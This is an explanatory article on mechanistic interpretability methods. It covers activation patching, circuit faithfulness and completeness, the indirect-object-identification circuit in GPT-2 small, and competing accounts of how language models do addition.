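# Interpreting general reasoning and narrow circuits in language models

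## What it takes to locate and explain a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers measure and alter the activity inside the network to try to recover the procedure that produced a given answer. Much of their work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text one piece at a time. The procedures inside these models emerge from a training process that developers design, and nobody writes them by hand.

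In recent years, researchers have found small sets of parts inside language models that carry out narrow jobs, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. People also use these models for proofs, plans and diagnoses, which require combining information in several steps and adapting to the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the methods that worked on the narrow jobs can also locate and explain this more general reasoning. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as locating and explaining it.

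### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, a model of 2020). Each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

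Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. Because layers write by addition, a researcher can ask what each part contributed to the total.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the writing. Each layer has several attention heads in parallel, which move information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them. A head, an MLP layer or a neuron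 counts as a component.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit 3 higher than "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about twenty times the probability (e³ ≈ 20).

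### Features and circuits

A model's activations are the numbers it computes during a run. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that represent a recognisable concept. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature both predict the presence of its concept and have a causal effect on behaviour that involves it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that a list of features doesn't explain how the model extracts them or what it does with them. Explaining this requires a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task.

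Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model with two layers and no MLPs. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model continues with "urs". A head in the first layer writes, at the position of "urs", a record that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, a head in the second layer finds the position with the matching record, copies "urs" from it and raises the logit of that token. This account locates the computation in two heads and the link between them. It also gives the rule they follow, which is to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The rule doesn't depend on the particular tokens, so anyone who knows it can predict what this circuit will do with a string of nonsense syllables.

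### Locating by intervention

Ablation is the crudest test of a component. It removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If the behaviour breaks, the component mattered, but it may have mattered for reasons of no interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The prompt is in English, concerns the Colosseum, and calls for a location. Ablating a component can spoil the answer by destroying any of this information.

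A contrast pair narrows things down. It consists of two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. Replace the Colosseum with the Louvre and only the landmark changes; translate the sentence into Italian and only the language does. Activation patching then copies activations from one prompt's run into the other's. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure in three runs:

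1. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. The patched run processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored value from the clean run.

The measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", on a scale where 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full restoration of the clean one:

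effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect of the patch is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so restoring one component recovers three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Researchers repeat the patch for every component and look for large effects.

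This score depends on the scale used. If the two cities shared all the probability, the same patch would score about 0.9 on a probability scale, because probabilities flatten out near 1. Logit differences also have a flaw, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A patch that merely damages the model pulls the two logits together. In the example, a patch that erased all preference between the cities would give a logit difference of 0, and so an effect of 0.25, even though it carried no information about Paris.

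A low score is also hard to interpret. If the answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, although both matter. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, therefore goes too far in treating an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere in the model. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run would catch both components, but it misses components that can stand in for each other. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss when the original was disrupted. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run thus tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, patching the other way tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

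How the prompt is corrupted also matters. Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject of factual prompts with random noise and found that the effects in GPT-2 XL (2019) were concentrated in a band of early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but swapped in a different landmark instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared, and across their variations, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on ordinary text, though they do not call the earlier result an illusion. A claim about where a computation happens is therefore relative to the method and prompts used to locate it.

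Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit still reproduces. If the full model's average logit difference is 4 and the circuit alone gives 3, faithfulness is 75%. Barez and colleagues put the usual range at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. High faithfulness can be misleading because some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may match or exceed the full model's score while missing much of the computation.

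### Why a location is not an explanation

The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit for everything it does, yet it explains nothing. Smaller circuits are more informative, but their faithfulness still measures only whether they include the right parts, not what those parts compute.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. It divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A patching sweep can map the parts very well without describing what they do.

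In the clean run, the activation of the component with an effect of 0.75 might represent the Eiffel Tower or the city of Paris, or it might only raise the logit of the token "Paris". All three readings fit the experiment equally well, and telling them apart requires patching the same activation into other prompts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", an activation that only raises the "Paris" logit should not produce "France", but one that represents the tower or the city could. In "The Colosseum was completed in the year", only an activation that represents the tower should shift the answer towards 1889. Explaining the component involves making predictions like these, which do not follow from its location alone.

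The right description of a computation may also be one that nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break numbers down into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, and knowing which neurons took part would not have revealed the method.

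Geiger and colleagues (2021) formalise the requirement as causal abstraction. In Barez and colleagues' summary, a high-level description, such as "landmark determines city, city determines answer", comes with a map from its variables to parts of the network. The description is correct if changing a variable in the description and changing the corresponding part of the network always have matching effects. For example, if setting "city" to Paris in the description makes the answer "Paris", patching the matching activation should change the model's answer in the same way, whichever landmarks one starts from. But Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the map can be complicated enough, even a randomly initialised network counts as an implementation of any procedure, because the map itself then performs the computation. A match is therefore weak evidence unless the map is simple.

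The choice of prompts also limits what patching can show. An example from Heimersheim and Nanda contrasts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will reveal components that handle the difference between the two people. It cannot reveal a component that works out that the answer must be a country, because that component is active in both runs. A result on such prompts also doesn't support claims about other kinds of prompts.

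### Three families of methods

Patching and ablation intervene on the model's own components and measure the effect on the output. They give direct causal evidence, but the component tested may be a whole attention head or MLP layer whose contents nobody can interpret.

Methods based on learned features first train an auxiliary model to re-express activations as a large set of features. People can often label these features, and only a few are active at a time. An attribution graph then shows which features led to an output on one prompt and how they influenced one another.

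Probes and lenses read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. A lens translates an activation from the middle of the model into vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step early, while the Jacobian lens estimates which tokens the activation would promote later.

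These methods differ most importantly in the evidence they provide. As Barez and colleagues stress, an accurate probe does not show that the model relies on what the probe detects, because a property can remain in an activation without any later layer using it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, similarly object that attention plots show where information may flow, but not what that information is or whether the answer depends on it. Attribution graphs rely on an approximation of the model and may miss part of its mechanism. All three are good sources of hypotheses, but confirming a hypothesis requires intervening on the original model.

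### From narrow tasks to general reasoning

A narrow task has a fixed prompt template, a single answer token and a known correct rule. General reasoning combines information in several steps, using operations that work across subjects and wordings. The two differ by degree in at least three ways.

Breadth of inputs is the range of prompts on which the behaviour occurs. Patching by token swaps needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail, which are easy to produce from a template but hard to produce from open-ended requests. The number of steps covers both silent reasoning, which the model does without writing it out, and the chain of thought, the steps it writes before its answer. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of one specific token, as Barez and colleagues note, so they largely miss behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Independence from content is the degree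 to which the same operation applies whatever the subject. A model that deduces correctly about cats but not about invented creatures may be recalling facts about cats.

Six cases, ordered roughly from narrow to general, fall at different points on these scales. One concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic.

| Case | Breadth of inputs | Number of steps | Independence from content |
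|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | A few sentence templates | A few silent steps before one token | Works for many names, within one sentence pattern |
| Adding numbers | Many pairs of numbers in a simple format | One operation with several parts | Works across numbers, and only numbers |
| Two-step facts and rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary sentences and verse, one prompt at a time | About two silent steps | Low for facts; planning a rhyme could apply to many words |
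| Deduction from rules given in the prompt | Puzzles that state their own rules | Several steps | High, if the model follows the rules and not their subject |
| Long written reasoning | Open-ended problems | Up to thousands of written tokens | Mixed: general moves applied to particular subjects |
| Internal concepts that many tasks share | Many tasks and subjects | Varies with the task | High, if the same representation serves them all |

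The range of a task's inputs does not determine how general the underlying computation is. Addition has a narrow range of inputs, yet a good explanation of it has to cover numbers that the researcher never tried. The steps in answering a two-step geography question may depend entirely on the particular facts, even though the question reads like ordinary language.

Three questions apply to every case. Which parts of the model did the researchers locate, and what did they intervene on to find them? What did they say those parts compute? Did that explanation hold on inputs not used to develop it? New names in an old template are a weaker test than new wording, which is a weaker test than a different type of problem that should require the same operation.

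## Choosing the right name in a sentence

A fluent reader completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs it. To their knowledge, this was the most complete account anyone had attempted of a natural behaviour in a language model. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, but researchers still test new methods on the circuit they found, so there is an unusual amount of evidence for and against it.

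Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the task narrow. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to its being about 35 times as probable.

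### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues claim that the model implements a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attribute the work to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
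|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Find that record, and with it the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
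| Name movers | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The final "to" | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it can't show whether one head affects another directly. They therefore introduced path patching, which replaces only one head's contribution to a chosen target and holds the other heads at their original values. They took the replacement values from prompts with the same template but three different names, so that no name repeated. Patching the direct paths from each head to the logits identified the name movers. Patching the paths into the name movers then identified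 the S-inhibition heads, and they repeated this step until they reached the second "John".

The induction heads are the same kind as the head that completed "Mr D" with "urs" in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Here, the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John". If they only copied the token after it, they would promote "went", which is useless for the task. Two of the four also copy in the usual way when the input is a repeated string of random tokens. So a correct description of a head in one setting was not enough to identify its role in another. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the pointer.

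The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its earlier position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Replacing both names with random ones preserves the position signal but not the identity, while swapping the first "John" with "Mary" inverts the position and preserves the identity. A simple sum fitted the results well:

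logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Position is 1 when that signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted. Identity is 1 when intact, 0 when taken from an unrelated name, and −1 when inverted. With position inverted and identity intact, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model did switch to "John". The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

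This formula is more informative than the three-step algorithm, and the two don't quite match. The algorithm removes a name from a list, whereas the heads mostly steer attention away from a position in the sentence.

The evidence for the name movers is also strong. When Wang and colleagues simulated each of the three heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They speculated that the negative name movers exist to guard against confident mistakes.

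### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. However, this test left all the MLP layers in place. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads depend on computation that the account doesn't describe.

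The backup name movers showed why faithfulness wasn't enough. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A circuit without those other heads could still score well, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the full model and F the average logit difference, then for any set K of the circuit's heads this gap should be small:

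|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should affect both alike. It did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

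A circuit is minimal if every head in it contributes. To test this, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose each head's effect. All 26 heads passed, although the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Only the completeness test showed what the simpler circuit lacked, and the two circuits did about equally badly on the most damaging sets. The three criteria are still used despite this. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), for example, adapts them to a circuit for a modified addition task.

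### Prompts that repeat both names

If both names occur twice, the algorithm should discard both and have nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Knowing the circuit helped them predict this weakness, though they conceded that somebody could have found such prompts without it.

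The model still chose correctly in more than three quarters of cases, which the algorithm cannot explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens inside the model. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each of three kinds: the original format, one with an added sentence such as "Mary was happy", and one with two added sentences about Mary. They ran each set through the full model and through Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table gives the logit differences, with faithfulness in brackets.

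| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | not needed |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

A logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability, so the full model handles prompts on which the algorithm should fail. The original circuit does even better, which suggests that it doesn't reproduce the model as it is supposed to.

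Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only repeated name whose information reaches the duplicate-token heads. The test replaces other paths into those heads with averages, including the path from the second "Mary", which erases the evidence that Mary is also repeated. The remaining heads receive information about only one duplicated name and suppress it, so the circuit outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second mention. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

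Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found no new heads. All 26 original heads took part, and restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's faithfulness to 77%. With a third "Mary", restoring another 10 connections gave a similar result. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That is true of the heads they located, but the algorithm does much worse. Both repeated names feed into the same components, so something has to determine which name the model suppresses. Word order seems to be part of the explanation, because the model does better when Mary comes first, and one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name appears first. Two S-inhibition heads also favour the second "John" even in the full model. Nainani and colleagues left the rest of the mechanism to future work, so for these prompts we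 have a good account of which heads are involved but no complete algorithm to replace the one that failed.

### How the test changes the score

S2 Hacking appeared on unusual prompts, but the choice of test also affects results on the original prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that researchers make in any ablation experiment, including which replacement values to use, at which token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made a different combination of choices.

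Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, but their 87% came from ablating whole heads, which kept connections that their account leaves out, such as those from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a summary post on the forum LessWrong, Miller and colleagues report that when they ablated every connection outside the circuit, it recovered close to 150% of the logit difference. The scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and also when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average (resample ablation). The number of prompts in the average also mattered, and averaging over about four was enough to reproduce the original 87%.

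Some of the variation comes from how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3 / 3.25 = 92%. Averaging the two separate ratios, 67% and 400%, gives 233%. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but a near-tie in the full model can inflate it almost without limit. The most extreme scores they report, in the tens of thousands of percent, probably reflect such near-ties more than the circuit.

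The spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the model's and the circuit's full output distributions, which avoids the problem with ratios. They found large divergences even on harmless inputs from the original task.

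Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps to define the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over prompts that all call for a name keeps that information and removes only which name it should be. A researcher therefore needs to use zeros to explain why the model outputs a name at all, but can use averages if they take that for granted. One reader of the post replied that a clear enough question always determines the correct ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed that this was their point. They disagreed about averages, which the reader saw as an approximation to resampling that takes less computation. Miller and colleagues answered that resampling a single prompt pushes the model towards that prompt's wrong answer.

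Researchers have not settled on one standard since. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings of automated circuit searches at once and obtained many different circuits for this one task in GPT-2 small. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but treats causal scrubbing as the more demanding goal. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from any input that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent, and even one of its conditions proved much harder to satisfy. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results under several ablations instead of choosing one. More scores may not be enough, because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases among circuits of equal size where the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness, even under resampling.

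A more direct improvement is to check whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the 26 heads with mean ablation. The circuit's answers matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The standard faithfulness score was 0.96 and did not reveal this gap. The gap remained when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, so it isn't simply because errors are close calls that any small disturbance would flip.

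They then searched for the missing influences and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some additions changed where the name movers attended, and one made the circuit output "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model did. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore describes how the model gets the right answer much better than it describes how the model chooses between two names.

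### One task, several mechanisms

Averaging over 15 templates also assumes the model handles them all the same way. Miller and colleagues had found that the circuit scored higher when the recipient's name came second than when it came first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the contributions that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups by name order, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. In Pythia-160M, another small model, minor wording changes mattered more. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages, the models again reused components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language.

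Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built variants of the task, such as one with three people instead of two or one in the passive voice, and used an automated method to find a circuit for each. To test transfer, they ran each circuit on a related variant and counted a failure if it did clearly worse than that variant's own circuit. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of variants transferred in only one direction and one in neither. Across three models, three of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so these results don't show a separate mechanism for every variant.

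They are compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads carried over, because a model can reuse the same heads and still need a new circuit. Nainani and colleagues' original circuit also failed to match the model on new prompts until they added connections, which they found by studying those prompts.

Wang and colleagues succeeded in locating a computation. The heads they identified recur under new prompts, and their account of the position signal predicted the effects of interventions fairly precisely. However, their three-step algorithm summarises only what the model usually does on sentences with one repeated name. It fails when both names repeat, and the circuit does not reproduce most of the model's errors even on the original templates. A circuit found on one set of templates is good evidence about which heads to examine on another set, but researchers still have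 to work out what those heads compute there.

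## Adding numbers

The circuit for indirect objects picks a word that is already in the prompt. The answer to a sum usually isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it. It does this mostly in the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not describe. The most complete explanation of such a computation is for a network that could only add numbers.

### A network trained only to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. Their main network, which had a single layer, received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed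 jump in accuracy known as grokking.

The network's method is to turn addition into rotation. It picks a whole number k, called a frequency, and places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. In practice this means storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and school trigonometry gives the result:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

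sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these two quantities. To score a candidate answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and the last step is only a weighted sum. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results:

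score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies k

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80 = 130, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. Giving the five frequencies equal weight, the scores for 17 and two wrong answers are:

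| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The last row shows why one frequency isn't enough. Eight steps at k = 14 come to nearly a whole turn, so 25 is almost tied with 17 until the other frequencies are added.

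Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights, activations and output. With a fitted weight for each frequency, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When they replaced the real logits with the formula's scores, error on unseen pairs fell. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others improved it slightly. The formula also covers pairs that the network never saw in training, which makes it an explanation in the full sense.

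It doesn't carry over easily, though. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be hard for other modular operations, because some have no neat formula. Even for modular addition, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some small transformers learn a different procedure from the Clock described above, which they named Pizza.

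### Partial rules in general models

General language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their prompts were bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find a circuit by activation patching and another 100 to test it. The models answered all of these prompts correctly.

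In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A probe at the final position could read the answer only from layer 16 onwards. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but it includes most of the model's MLP layers, so it does very little to narrow down which parts of the model do the addition.

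Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high, and many of these responded to a recognisable pattern. One neuron is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each of these rules is far too weak to give an answer alone, but they can be combined. If one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a few more rules of this kind could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

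They sorted the neurons automatically, assigning a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. This assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. In a second test, they chose which neurons to ablate by matching them to the numbers in each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while ablating the same number of other important neurons lowered it much less.

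The labels predict fairly well which neurons a given problem depends on, but not which problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected failures to come from a shortage of relevant rules, but the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The two groups did differ, though only slightly, in how strongly those neurons promoted the correct answer. A list of rules alone leaves out these strengths, which the answer depends on.

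The researchers also looked for something like grokking, in which a general method replaces an earlier one. Pythia-6.9B's developers released copies of the model from different stages of training. In the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, the rules were already the main source of correct answers. The model gradually gained more rules after that, with no sign of a general method replacing them.

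### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

When they compared GPT-J's activations for different numbers, they found a component that grows steadily with the number and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this one has four circles:

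helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix that converts the nine values in the brackets into a vector the size of the model's hidden state. The numbers 36 and 46 sit at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, because they have the same last digit. They differ on the circle with period 100 and on the line. The numbers 17 and 117 differ only on the line.

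To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix fitted to the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation, so the helix's nine values reproduced about 86% of the effect. A nine-dimensional summary that keeps the directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, which shows that the helix isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

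The helix worked less well on tasks other than addition and subtraction. It did worse than the generic summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The main evidence is that a helix for a + b fits the activations at the final position well. At some layers, patching in this nine-value description restored the answer better than patching in a generic 27-dimensional summary.

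They also modelled the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. When these fitted waves replaced the real inputs, the neurons kept about 75% of their accuracy.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, the addition itself. They suspect that the MLP layers combine the two helices with trigonometric identities like those in the small network, but they have shown only what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out. They also found weaker support for the a + b helix in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they allow that the Clock may be one method among several.

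### Comparing the two accounts

Most of the two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles contradict each other. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and traced the computation to a small share of the neurons in the later MLP layers, but they describe those neurons differently. For example, a neuron's input might follow cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), which is a wave on the helix with period 10. This input is positive only when the sum ends in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and highest when it ends in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues could fairly classify the neuron under a rule about the last digit. Many of their partial rules may describe waves like this one after the neuron has cut off the negative half.

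Researchers still disagree about how the parts fit together. In the Clock account, the neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 jointly build one object, the helix for a + b, which later layers read. In the heuristics account, the rules work independently and their effects add up. A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" also has a sharp boundary that a few smooth waves can only approximate. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued, in response to earlier work on waves in number representations, that the waves were only part of a more complex mechanism. The 75% that Kantamneni and Tegmark recovered is consistent with that view. Demonstrating the trigonometric step in a general model would be strong evidence for the Clock, but its supporters have so far only inferred that step.

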